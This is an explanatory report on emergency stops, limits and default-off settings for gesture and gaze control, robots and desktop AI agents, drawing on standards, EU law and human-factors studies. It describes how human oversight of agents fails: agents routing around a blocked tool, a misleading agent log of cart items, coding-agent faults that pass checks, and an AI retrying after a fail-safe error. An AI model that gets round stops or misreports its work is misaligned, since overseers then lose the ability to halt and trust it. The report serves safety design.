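A raised index finger on a gesture mouse works like a two-position switch, read by a camera. A programmer could add the third position, for example by making a pinch mean on and both an open hand and a fist mean off. Clenching the hand would then stop the pointer, provided that the tracker recognised the fist. A switch wired to the computer would not depend on the tracker. However, many people use gesture or gaze control because of conditions such as tremor or spasms, which may leave them unable to hold any switch halfway. With an AI agent, a user who has to hold a switch for the whole task might as well do much of the task themselves, so an enabling device makes sense only for short, risky steps such as a payment.

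The relevant standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218-1, whose 2025 revision includes cybersecurity requirements. The certification company SGS (2026) announced that a series of robot arms from the manufacturer DOBOT had met these requirements, after an assessment that covered access control, secure communication, protection of the robot's configuration and secure software updates. SGS sells such assessments, so its announcement is stronger evidence that the requirements exist than that they are effective. Still, the requirements address a real gap, because someone who can rewrite a robot's speed limit over a network can remove a safeguard without touching the stop button.

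### A robot that falls when it loses power

A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to a machine's motors. An arm bolted to the floor can lose power and stay where it is, but a two-legged humanoid robot falls because it needs its motors to stay upright.

If the robot fell like a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall, leaning 5 degrees when the power went off, it would hit the floor after about 1.2 seconds, with its top moving at about 7 metres a second. A real robot would fold at the knees and hips and land differently, but a person standing within 1.7 metres of it would have little more than a second to notice and step away.

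A humanoid robot's emergency stop can conflict with ISO 13850, which requires that a person be able to press the button without first weighing the consequences, and that the stop create no new hazard. If a humanoid has pinned someone against a wall, pressing the button may bring the whole machine down on them.

One answer is a category 1 stop in which the robot crouches or sits down before the power goes off. This works only if the balance software works, and a fault in that software may be why somebody pressed the button. A timer outside the software can cut the power after, say, two seconds, whatever the robot is doing, but a hand moving at 1 metre a second can travel 2 metres in that time. Cutting power to the arms at once and leaving it on in the legs would reduce this risk, but limp arms would shift the robot's weight and drop any load.

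Another option is to keep the robot standing still under power. This is a category 2 stop, which can't serve as the emergency stop but may do for routine pauses. The builder can also accept that the robot will fall and keep people out of its reach, which is feasible in a warehouse aisle but hardly in a kitchen. Researchers are also working on the fall itself. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found work on compliant mechanisms, which give way on contact, and on control that copes with hardware failures and falls. It also found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

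ISO is working on a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. ISO's *Robotics*, the project's official page, describes its subject as industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they could become unstable without power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots and those that balance on wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said at a conference covered by ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) that the committee grouped the robots by what happens when they lose power. She said the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is because the number of arms and legs varies.

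ISO approved work on the standard in May 2025, and by mid-2026 committee members were commenting on a first draft (stage 30.20). Franklin said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and aimed to publish around May 2028. Until then the committee can change any requirement, including those on stopping.

Even the finished standard will leave out many humanoids. The draft covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it excludes household robots. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, such as a humanoid that a person drives by hand gestures, although the operator could lose control of it just as software could.

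Franklin stressed that standards are voluntary agreements and not law. In her account companies follow them anyway, because customers and regulators ask for certification.

### The European Machinery Regulation

European law makes several of these rules compulsory. From 20 January 2027, machines sold in the EU will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023), which replaces a 2006 directive.

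Its emergency-stop rules closely resemble ISO 13850. The device must be easy to see and quick to reach, and must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. The stop must last until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must only permit a restart, not trigger one. The stop must work in every operating mode and serve as a backup to other safeguards.

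Portable hand-held machines are exempt here too, but the regulation requires that they present no risk of continuing to run after the operator lets go of the handles, or that their makers take equivalent steps. This may be why they can do without a red button, since the operator is already holding the control and can stop the machine by letting go. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a gesture mouse, which may look like a hand-operated device but has no handle to release.

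The regulation doesn't apply to a mouse cursor. It defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, and it excludes information technology equipment already covered by the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. But if the same gesture program steers a wheeled robot, the robot's maker has to comply. Software that performs a safety function can itself count as a regulated product if a company sells it separately. Many prototypes are exempt because the regulation excludes machines built specially for research and used temporarily in a laboratory.

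The regulation also requires the other two safeguards, default-off and limits. A machine may start, or restart after any stoppage, only when someone deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose. Machines in automatic mode may restart by themselves if this creates no hazard. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must keep it within its "defined task and movement space". Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings, even while the machine is learning, if the change could create a hazard.

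Mobile machines have separate rules for their travelling function, because the general section on stopping, including the emergency stop, does not apply to it. A driver must be able to slow and stop a self-propelled machine with a main control. Where safety requires it, the machine also needs a fully independent emergency control. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if it receives no validation signal within a specified time. The regulation lets the manufacturer set the time limit for this last check, a watchdog, so the half-second default in ROS 2 could be acceptable for a slow robot and far too long for a fast one.

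Where relevant, a person may supervise an autonomously travelling machine from a distance. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while able to see its working area directly or indirectly. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive. Remote supervision therefore works somewhat like an enabling device, although the supervisor is not required to pay attention.

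Two-legged humanoid robots will struggle to meet the regulation's requirements that machinery be stable enough not to overturn and that no moving part or held object fall when the power supply fails. Where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close to it as possible. ISO 25785-1, once finished, could help settle how close is close enough for a humanoid that falls.

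### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt a system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This rule fits an AI that controls a mouse cursor better than machinery law does, because it doesn't require the system to have moving parts. But it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

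One group of these consists of stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An agent that clicks through job applications and rejects some of them probably belongs in this group. A webcam mouse for general use and an agent that tidies a user's folders probably fall outside it, even if the agent deletes the wrong folder.

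The obligation was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside certain regulated products.

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Before that, the maker of a robot with an AI safety component could have faced two sets of duties, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Until it does,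 a robot's stop depends on the general machinery rules, which cover stops in more detail than the AI Act's single clause.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a preprint by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points out that the Act never defines a safe state or explains how a system should reach one. The Act also gives no public authority the power to use the button. The supplier must build in the stop, and the organisation that uses the system must assign people who can operate it. If that organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and notify others, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

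ISO 13850 is more specific than Article 14(4)(e), which does not mention a latch, a separate reset, or a ban on restarting at reset. A pause button that the agent could undo might satisfy the clause's wording, but it would hardly serve the clause's purpose.

### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Perez compared forty legal and voluntary instruments on AI from several jurisdictions, international bodies and companies. Only seven contain any binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. They are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

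The count depends on how one groups the instruments. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which address much the same problem. Counting them as one would make the result seven out of 28, or a quarter instead of a sixth. Perez also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and his list does not include the Machinery Regulation. His survey therefore describes AI law, and it understates what the law requires for a robot in Europe.

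Few of the seven laws would help someone who has lost control of their cursor. California's act, for instance, makes a provider revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation. In Vietnam, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident with technical measures to correct, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can order a suspension. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. Perez doubts that a power spread over so many agencies could work in an emergency.

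Voluntary company policies go no further. Perez examined those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and none requires developers to build in a way to interrupt a running system. Microsoft's comes closest, because its developers have to describe how they would turn a feature off and how long the shutdown would take to reach every endpoint, a delay that is part of the stop latency.

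He thinks the gap exists partly because lawmakers tend to picture a stop as one switch. An AI agent has at least six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies may control them, and halting one can leave the others running. If the provider stops the model, a click the model has already requested may still go through. If someone blocks one tool, the program may reach the same goal with another. None of these interventions cancels an order the agent has already placed.

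This argument is strongest for agents that work across many online services. An agent that acts only through a person's mouse and keyboard is simpler to stop, because every click passes through one operating system. Cutting off input there ends its control of the pointer, even if the model keeps producing requests in a data centre. That advantage disappears once the agent can also run commands or call online services directly.

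The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would go further than current American law. Developers above a certain size would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a defined incident. Perez notes that the bill would also require developers to preserve the model and its records during a stop, which no other American proposal does. But the bill is aimed at large developers and national emergencies, so a person using a computer would still depend on whatever stop the maker of the application or operating system provided.

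## Experiments on accidental commands and on how fast people stop a machine

Researchers have measured stopping times and how often a gaze or gesture program acts on a movement that its user didn't mean as a command, in laboratory experiments that often had only a dozen or so participants. ISO 13850 sets no maximum stopping time and can't be used to predict the rate of accidental commands. The measured stopping times come from robots and cars, so they may not apply directly to a mouse pointer.

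### The Midas touch

The best-known kind of false activation comes from gaze control. *The Use of Eye Movements in Human-Computer Interaction Techniques* (Jacob, 1991) describes attempts at the US Naval Research Laboratory to operate a desktop computer partly by eye. In the simplest design, the pointer follows the eyes and a look counts as a command. Jacob called this empowering at first but soon unworkable, because "you cannot look anywhere without issuing a command". He named the problem after King Midas, whose touch turned everything to gold, including his food. It arises because people have to look at things to see them, and software usually cannot distinguish those looks from commands.

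The signal is also messy. The eyes jump between fixations of 200 to 600 milliseconds and jitter throughout without the person noticing. Jacob's tracker was accurate to one or two degrees, which is about 1 to 2 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. He first tried averaging the positions, but this slowed down the jumps. His program then reported a fixation only after the gaze had stayed within about half a degree for 100 milliseconds, and ended it after 50 milliseconds of data more than a degree away. In one example, three seconds of erratic data became about six fixations, which matched what the user thought he had been doing. Detecting a fixation does not show whether the person wanted anything to happen.

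Hand control has the same problem, as in the example of the wave to a colleague. Brain control has it too, because the brain keeps producing signals even when the person doesn't want to move a pointer.

### What the remedies cost

The most common way to prevent accidental clicks in gaze control is *dwell time*, where the program clicks only after the user has looked at a target for a set period. *Predicting Selection Intention in Real-Time with Bayesian-based ML Model* (2024) gives the usual range as about 600 to 1,200 milliseconds. An ordinary fixation can last 600 milliseconds, so a shorter threshold would turn many ordinary looks into clicks. Dwell time also slows the user down. With a dwell time of one second, someone using an on-screen keyboard can type at most 60 characters a minute, or about 12 words, even if their eyes move between keys instantly. According to the same paper, dwell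 also remains less accurate than other selection methods.

*GazeBlend* (2025) measured how often people selected something by accident when using dwell on a phone. When participants used dwell both to move between screens and to select, the mean false selection rate was 41% on the home screen and 5% in a music player. When they used gestures to move between screens and dwell only to select, the rates fell to 21% and 3%. Much of the improvement probably came from avoiding the accidental selections that people made with dwell alone as they looked from the navigation button to the music player.

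Halving the errors helps, but one false selection in five is still a lot. The results varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points around the mean of 41%. The screen seems to have mattered more than the technique, since dwell alone produced eight times as many errors on the home screen as in the music player. *GazeBlend* suggests that the number, size and placement of targets affect performance. A designer may therefore prevent many false clicks by leaving empty space around the icons.

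In another approach, tested in *Interactions par franchissement grâce à un système de suivi du regard* (2025), participants selected things by moving their gaze across a trigger, so they could rest their eyes elsewhere without selecting anything. Novices performed about as well as with dwell, and people with experience of gaze control did better. Crossing removes the wait, but the eyes also cross the screen when someone reads, so the triggers have to lie away from the text.

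People can also use a hand gesture to confirm what they select by looking. *PinchCatcher* (2025) compared several ways of adding objects to a selection while looking at them, including pinching the fingers, dwelling (keeping the eyes on the object), and swiping or tilting the hand. Swiping did best on errors and usability. Participants found dwelling comfortable because their hands could stay still, but it was limited by the Midas touch, where people select things just by looking at them. Confirming by hand can also cause errors, because people sometimes pinch before their eyes reach the object.

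An *engagement gesture*, such as Wang and Xie's raised index finger, is a deliberate movement that switches input on. Ordinary movements then count as commands. The user makes the gesture once per period of use, so it adds little effort to an hour of steady work but a good deal for someone who clicks once every few minutes. It works only if people rarely make the gesture in ordinary life, and they raise an index finger rather often. A confirming switch requires one extra action per click, but it still protects the user from accidental clicks after input is on.

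None of these error rates can replace the frame error rate assumed in the earlier calculation of false clicks per day, because participants in a selection experiment are selecting things nearly all the time, while a working day also includes reading, eating and talking to colleagues.

### Stopping a robot

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, had nine men watch a robot arm move back and forth to a target and press a button if it went too far. In each trial the arm made 20 to 30 movements, three of which overran at random. At 15 centimetres a second, the men took about 0.4 seconds to stop the arm, and it went 6 centimetres too far. At 45 centimetres a second, they took about 0.25 seconds, and it went 10.9 centimetres too far. Tripling the speed less than doubled the overrun, because people see a fast error sooner. A pointer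 that drifts slowly may likewise go unnoticed for longer than one that jumps across the screen.

These times are far shorter than the 1.5 seconds assumed in the gesture-mouse calculation. But the men had practised, had nothing else to do, and knew what kind of fault to expect. In a 1984 experiment that Helander and colleagues cite, Sugimoto and others tested a more surprising fault. When participants pressed a button to make the robot rise, it came towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to stop it. The mean plus two standard deviations was 1.42 seconds, which is a more cautious figure for a designer to use.

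A Japanese safety association endorsed a speed limit of 14 centimetres a second for robot arms while people program them. At that speed, an arm travels 20 centimetres in 1.42 seconds. American and international standards of the time allowed 25 centimetres a second, which would take the arm 36 centimetres in the same time. Helander and colleagues called the higher limit "clearly arbitrary" and noted that the Japanese limit seemed to be the only one derived from an experiment with people.

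Reaching the button is usually the smaller part of the delay in stopping a machine. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed twelve men holding a mock-up of the handset used to program robots. When the robot moved erratically, they lifted their fingers from a touch pad and pressed the stop button. On average, they took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds from lifting their fingers to pressing the button, depending on its position and size. A button 2.5 centimetres wide was over 7% quicker to press than a button half as wide, and a button on the front of the handset was quicker to press than one on its edges.

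Those times exclude noticing the fault, and the hand started close to the button. For longer distances, Helander and colleagues propose a version of Fitts's law, a standard formula for aimed movements:

reach time = k × log₂(D/S + 0.5),

where D is the distance to the button, S is its size and k is about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. With k at 0.1, a 3-centimetre button 5 centimetres away takes 0.11 seconds. A 1.5-centimetre key 40 centimetres away takes 0.48, close to the half second assumed earlier. The formula does not include the time people spend trying to remember which key it is.

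Distraction slows people down as well. In *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, Fukaya (1993) asked nine people aged 64 to 75 and four aged 22 to 24 to press a stop button when an industrial robot suddenly started to move. When they only watched the robot, the older group took 0.26 seconds on average and the younger group 0.24. When they also had to read numbers aloud from a screen, the times rose to 0.38 and 0.31.

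Both groups reacted faster with a hand resting on the robot, taking 0.30 and 0.23 seconds while reading aloud. The arm tugged at their hands whether or not they were paying attention. Sound worked badly in a preliminary test with a small robot, where participants who had to listen for its motor missed 30% of the starts from half a metre away and 50% from a metre and a half.

Fukaya also mounted the stop button on the robot's arm, hoping that a runaway arm would stop itself by pressing the button against the person's hand. This made the young participants slightly quicker, but they still had to press the button with a finger. It is hard to hold a hand firmly in mid-air, so their hands moved with the robot.

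Someone watching a pointer feels no tug. *Eye Tracking and Eye-Based Human–Computer Interaction* explains that sudden movement at the edge of vision quickly attracts attention, which helps the user notice the pointer moving. But pointers often move for good reasons, so the user has to judge that this particular movement is wrong, which is harder than seeing a still robot start. A false click may involve no movement at all. The times measured in the robot experiments are therefore close to the shortest a computer user could hope for.

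### Taking back the wheel

Drivers of partly automated cars are closer to people who have let software take over and turned to something else. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a warning or a road hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Across 520 experimental conditions, the mean times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

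At 400 pixels a second, a runaway pointer would travel 1,088 pixels in 2.72 seconds, more than half the width of a large screen. But the average conceals a good deal about how people behave. Comparisons within studies gave these differences:

| Change in the situation | Effect on mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Doing a hands-free visual task | 0.29 seconds slower |
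| More time available before the limit | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Getting a request to take over, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | 1.41 seconds faster |

The last comparison rests on five or fewer studies, but it suggests that gesture and agent software could be easily improved by making a sound before a risky action instead of only showing a message. Drivers who had longer to respond took longer, so the averages are not pure reaction times and partly measure how rushed people felt. In the slowest study, participants had a 60-second countdown and used almost 20 seconds of it.

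The sources disagree about whether older people are slower. Fukaya's older participants were slower when they had a second task, although three of the nine did as well as the younger participants. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age across the driving studies. Thirteen people are too few to settle the question, and other factors may outweigh a difference of a tenth of a second in a task that takes several seconds.

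Taking over a car can be slower than stopping a computer, because a driver often has to put down a phone and find the wheel and pedals, whereas a computer user may need only one key. It can also be faster, because the car usually warns the driver to take over, while software that has gone wrong may give no warning. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the same results, Martens and Zhang (2020) add that averages hide the slow drivers, who are the ones likely to crash, and that a quick take-over may still be a bad one.

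### Why participants are too ready

People in a stopping experiment know that something will go wrong, usually within minutes. Collins told his participants that the robot was newly installed and prone to malfunctions, and gave them 20 practice stops before he started measuring. Fukaya warns that people are bad at waiting for a fault that may never come. He notes that inspection departments mix defective items with good ones to keep their inspectors alert.

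Helander and colleagues offer a way to think about this, using signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether an uncertain signal is real. An observer should stop the machine only when what they see is β times more likely under a fault than under normal operation. In the standard form of the theory,

β = ((1 − p)/p) × (a + c)/(b + d),

where p is the share of movements that are dangerous, a is the value of leaving a safe movement alone, b the cost of missing a dangerous one, c the cost of a needless stop and d the value of a necessary one. If three movements in 30 are faulty, as in some of their trials, (1 − p)/p is 9. If one in 10,000 is faulty, it is 9,999. With the same costs, someone in ordinary use should therefore demand about 1,100 times stronger evidence before pressing the button. Real people adjust less than this, and Helander and colleagues allow for it with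 an extra term, but the direction is clear.

The formula also supports ISO's rule that nobody should have to weigh the consequences of an emergency stop. Anything that makes a needless stop worse, such as pressure to keep a production line moving or an AI agent's half-finished task, raises c, and the observer then waits longer or doesn't press at all. Making a stop easy to undo lowers c, so the observer should press sooner.

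### Noticing an agent's mistakes

Robot and driving experiments measure reaction time from an event that people can see. But an AI agent's mistake may look like ordinary progress, in which case the person never reacts.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser while its user watches. The user can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser at any moment, and must approve any action the agent can't reverse. Twelve employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with AI agents, ran three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections, and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket costs. In the pizza failure, the participant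 believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, when the browser showed only two.

A takeover button is of little use to someone who doesn't notice that they need to take over. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a further study, twelve participants found errors faster with this display, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The sample was small, and participants were checking for errors, which most users would do less carefully. The result is a reason not to treat a better activity log as a substitute for limits on what the agent can do.

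Coding agents produce a similar pattern. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes introduced a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes introduced one that passed them. Participants readily caught the faults that made the checks fail. They often missed the faults that passed, while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks or misread the evidence. In earlier interviews, one person described scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked, and another said that a citation of a non-existent article had "snapped me out of it". Writing code differs from clicking through a desktop, but errors in both can go unnoticed because nothing visibly fails.

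*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 16 kinds of *dark pattern*. These are designs, such as pre-ticked consent boxes, that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. In one condition, a person watched the agent and could override it at any time. Supervised agents avoided more of the dark patterns than agents working alone, but still fell for some. The supervisors' attention narrowed, and they found the job mentally tiring. The error rates are dated because today's agents are more capable, but the supervisors' limits probably still apply.

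*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that users interrupted agents that got stuck in a loop or ignored a requirement, such as a price limit. Some users stopped the agent before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo, particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat because of errors. This fits the driving result that people take over one second faster after they have done it once. New users, who have not yet seen the agent fail, are therefore likely to be the slowest to stop it.

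### Whether people keep the preset option

Keeping a setting off by default protects people who never think about it, so the protection depends on how many people leave settings alone. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 sets of results from 73,675 people, comparing opt-out choices, in which the option was preselected, with opt-in choices, in which people had to select it. In yes-or-no decisions, preselecting an option raised its take-up by an average of 27 percentage points. Across all the results, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

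The effect varied a great deal. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten showed no significant effect and two were significantly negative. Defaults worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones. If the average effect held for a gesture mouse that came with every laptop, about 270 fewer owners in 1,000 would have it running if it were off by default than if it were on by default. This figure is only an illustration, because choosing a pension plan or an electricity tariff differs from switching on a camera.

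Because of the same inertia, many users will not have a working stop key when they need one if they have to set it up first. The control function should therefore be off by default and the stop function on, as PyAutoGUI's fail-safe is.

Defaults have a stronger effect when people read them as advice. If a feature is off by default, people may think its maker doesn't recommend it, which could put off someone it would help. Asking people to choose seems to reduce this problem. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites an organ-donation study in which 82% agreed to donate when donating was the default, 42% when it wasn't, and 79% when they had to choose. A setup screen could ask whether the user wants to control the pointer by hand, with neither answer preselected. Most people would presumably decline, and the function would still be off until someone chose it.

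### When gaze or gesture is the only input

Jacob noted that real-time eye input had mostly served quadriplegic users. Someone who can move only their eyes may need the gaze pointer to reach the setting that turns it on, so leaving it off by default can lock them out. If the program is off after every restart, an overnight update can leave them without the pointer until somebody comes by. They can't use a keyboard stop, and even a stop they can operate may be dangerous, because they may need the pointer to speak or call for help.

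This objection rules out the simplest version of default-off, in which the program turns off after every restart, but not a weaker version. A helper can enable the program once, with the user's agreement, and the setting can then survive restarts. After each restart, the program would be armed and waiting for an engagement gesture. The function would still be off by default on everyone else's computer.

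A rest zone, a part of the screen where looking does nothing, gives such a user a way to pause. The crossing experiment suggests that an interface can include such areas without making novices slower than they are with dwell. With a tracker like Jacob's, which could be off by 2 centimetres, the zone needs a margin of at least 2 centimetres on every side. But a rest zone depends on the tracker, so it isn't an escape hatch. If the tracker reports the wrong position, the user may be looking straight at the zone while the program clicks elsewhere.

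Closing the eyes might work better. Jacob's tracker could not distinguish a blink from a failure to find the eye, and his program ignored gaps in tracking of up to 200 milliseconds. A program could treat any gap of, say, two seconds as a stop, so that closed eyes, a blocked camera and a lost signal would all have the same safe result. A sound could confirm the stop to someone whose eyes are shut. The user would still need another way to stop if the program froze or the tracker kept reporting a false position.

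A voice stop does not depend on the camera, so it can work in some cases when the tracker fails. However, many people who rely on gaze cannot speak clearly enough to use it, and a television in the room might trigger it. For someone who can reliably move one part of the body, such as a cheek or a finger, a physical switch wired to the operating system would be a stronger safeguard than a stop that depends on voice or the tracker.

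A caregiver's switch can work as an escape hatch if it cuts off the program's input from outside. But the caregiver may be reading or in another room, and the driving studies suggest that someone holding a phone would lose more than a second even after an alert. The caregiver also can't tell a wrong click from an intended one unless the user can signal distress, and the switch gives the caregiver the power to silence the user.

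What the stop disables therefore matters as much as who can press it. For this user, a safe stop would disable clicking, dragging and typing but keep a call for help working, preferably through separate equipment. The user should also be able to reset the stop without a caregiver, perhaps by looking at three marked places in a set order, which would seldom happen by accident. A badly calibrated tracker could make that sequence impossible, so the caregiver would also need a way to reset the stop.

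## How released software and devices stop, limit and switch on control

Gesture mice and desktop agents differ considerably in how they are stopped, what limits they have and what their default settings are. Most public information about these choices comes from the makers' documentation, which press reports tend to repeat. PyAutoGUI is easier to check, because anyone can read its code and users post the errors they run into. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all changed how their agents operate a computer, so the date of a description matters.

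### Pushing the mouse into a corner

According to its manual, PyAutoGUI can't detect whether a key is down, so it can't watch for a stop key on its own. Its corner fail-safe relies on the pointer instead, even when the pointer is what has gone wrong.

The library checks the corners only when a script calls one of its functions, so the stop can come late. In the forum question *What is the purpose of the pyautogui failsafe*, a user describes moving the mouse into a corner while a script was waiting two seconds between clicks. The error came only after the wait, from the check at the start of a later click. This delay is harmless if the script is only waiting, but a script can also act without PyAutoGUI, for example by deleting files directly, and the fail-safe does not affect those actions.

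The check may not interrupt a long drag. notebook.community's *Lesson 48* reproduces part of an older version of the code, in which the function for a relative move runs the check once and then starts the routine that moves the pointer. The manual doesn't mention another check during the movement, so a programmer shouldn't count on one. In one of the manual's examples, a single call takes 3 seconds to type "Hello world!" with a quarter of a second between letters. If no check runs during the movement and a user pushes the mouse into a corner early in a two-second drag, the program will pull the pointer back onto its path.

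A programmer can make a long drag safer by splitting it into short steps, pressing the button, making several brief moves and then releasing it. But if the user triggers the fail-safe between two steps, the button stays down, because the check in the older code only raises an error. The programmer then has to catch the error and release the button. That release can fail because it is also a PyAutoGUI call and the pointer is still in the corner, so the programmer has to switch the fail-safe off for that one call.

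Scripts that catch errors can also defeat PyAutoGUI's fail-safe. Programmers often make an overnight job catch every error and try again, so that one missing window doesn't end it. Such a script would start moving the mouse again as soon as the pointer left the corner. The fail-safe is therefore a latched stop only if the programmer makes it one.

The user has to move the mouse quickly to reach the corner. On a 1,920 × 1,080 screen, each corner is about 1,100 pixels from the centre, and the user may have only the tenth of a second between calls to get there. With a mouse that moves the pointer 800 pixels per inch of hand movement, this takes a fast but feasible flick of about 3.5 centimetres. It is harder on a trackpad. With a second monitor, the pointer can slide across the shared edge instead of stopping in the corner, so the user should aim for a side with no other screen.

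Older versions of PyAutoGUI recognised only the top left corner. A changelog hosted by Safety CLI dates the addition of the other three to June 2019. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.toolkits.pyautogui_toolkit*, which lets AI models operate a desktop through PyAutoGUI, switches on the same fail-safe and reads the screen size to keep coordinates within bounds. A comment in the code still mentions only the upper left corner. Unlike a fixed script, an AI model may try the click again if the toolkit reports the fail-safe to it as an ordinary error.

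### Gesture control in glasses and on a map

XREAL's display glasses can use a camera to track the wearer's hand and move a cursor. According to XREAL's *Gesture Settings*, gesture control is off by default and its switch is in a submenu called "lab". The wearer can also assign a shortcut key that turns it on and off. The key should stop control more reliably than a gesture because it doesn't depend on the camera recognising a hand, but the wearer has to set it up in advance.

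According to XREAL's *Cursor Control*, the cursor stops responding when the camera loses sight of the hand. If the hand returns within about five seconds, control resumes automatically; otherwise, the cursor deactivates. Five seconds is ten times the default timeout of the ROS 2 wheel controller, but the wait is fairly harmless because XREAL's cursor stays still. Resuming automatically is riskier, because a wearer who lowers a hand to pick up a cup and raises it again four seconds later regains control of the cursor even if they don't want it.

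Deactivation may not help much either, because XREAL tells wearers to reactivate the cursor by putting their hands back into view. Elsewhere, the same guide tells them to activate it by pinching thumb and forefinger. If the pinch isn't needed, wearers could reactivate the cursor without meaning to when they reach for something. XREAL also doesn't explain what happens if the hand disappears during a drag, which the wearer performs by holding a pinch. The glasses could release the item at once, after five seconds or only when the hand returns.

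Clenching the hand into a fist freezes the cursor, much as clenching a three-position switch stops a robot, but XREAL intends the fist as a way to reposition the hand without moving the cursor. Wearers need this because the cursor follows changes in the hand's position, so the two gradually drift apart. The cursor moves again as soon as the hand opens. Wearers who find the cursor too sensitive can lower its sensitivity, which has five settings and defaults to 3. A lower setting reduces how far the cursor moves for a given hand movement, but XREAL doesn't describe it as a maximum speed, and a large enough tracking error could still throw the cursor across the screen.

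Mantis, a web application hosted at MIT, lets users control a map with hand gestures. According to Mantis' *Gesture control*, the function is off by default, and the user has to turn it on in every session. The program then ignores the user's hand until the user holds it in a neutral pose for about a quarter of a second, after which gestures move the map. If the program recognises no gesture for about three seconds, it goes back to ignoring the hand.

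This comes close to separate armed and active states, and it handles the wave to a colleague rather well. In Mantis, an open, moving hand pans the map, and a hand performing a gesture doesn't count as neutral. A wave alone therefore shouldn't activate anything, although a hand that pauses briefly before waving might. Pointing at a place for two-thirds of a second selects it, and a progress bar shows the user that a selection is coming.

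Mantis also pauses when the user switches to another browser tab, and turning gesture control off releases the camera. The program controls only its own map, not the system pointer, so a wrong gesture can at worst move the map or select the wrong place. Restricting control to the program itself may be the best limit for gesture programs that don't need the whole desktop.

### Agents on the person's own desktop

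Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), published on 23 March, introduced computer use in Claude Code, a programming tool, and Claude Cowork, which handles office tasks. The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026) dates the Windows version to 3 April. In both apps, Claude operates the screen only when it lacks a more direct connection to the service it needs. This reduces how long it controls the pointer, but a message sent through a direct connection can do as much damage as one sent by clicking "Send".

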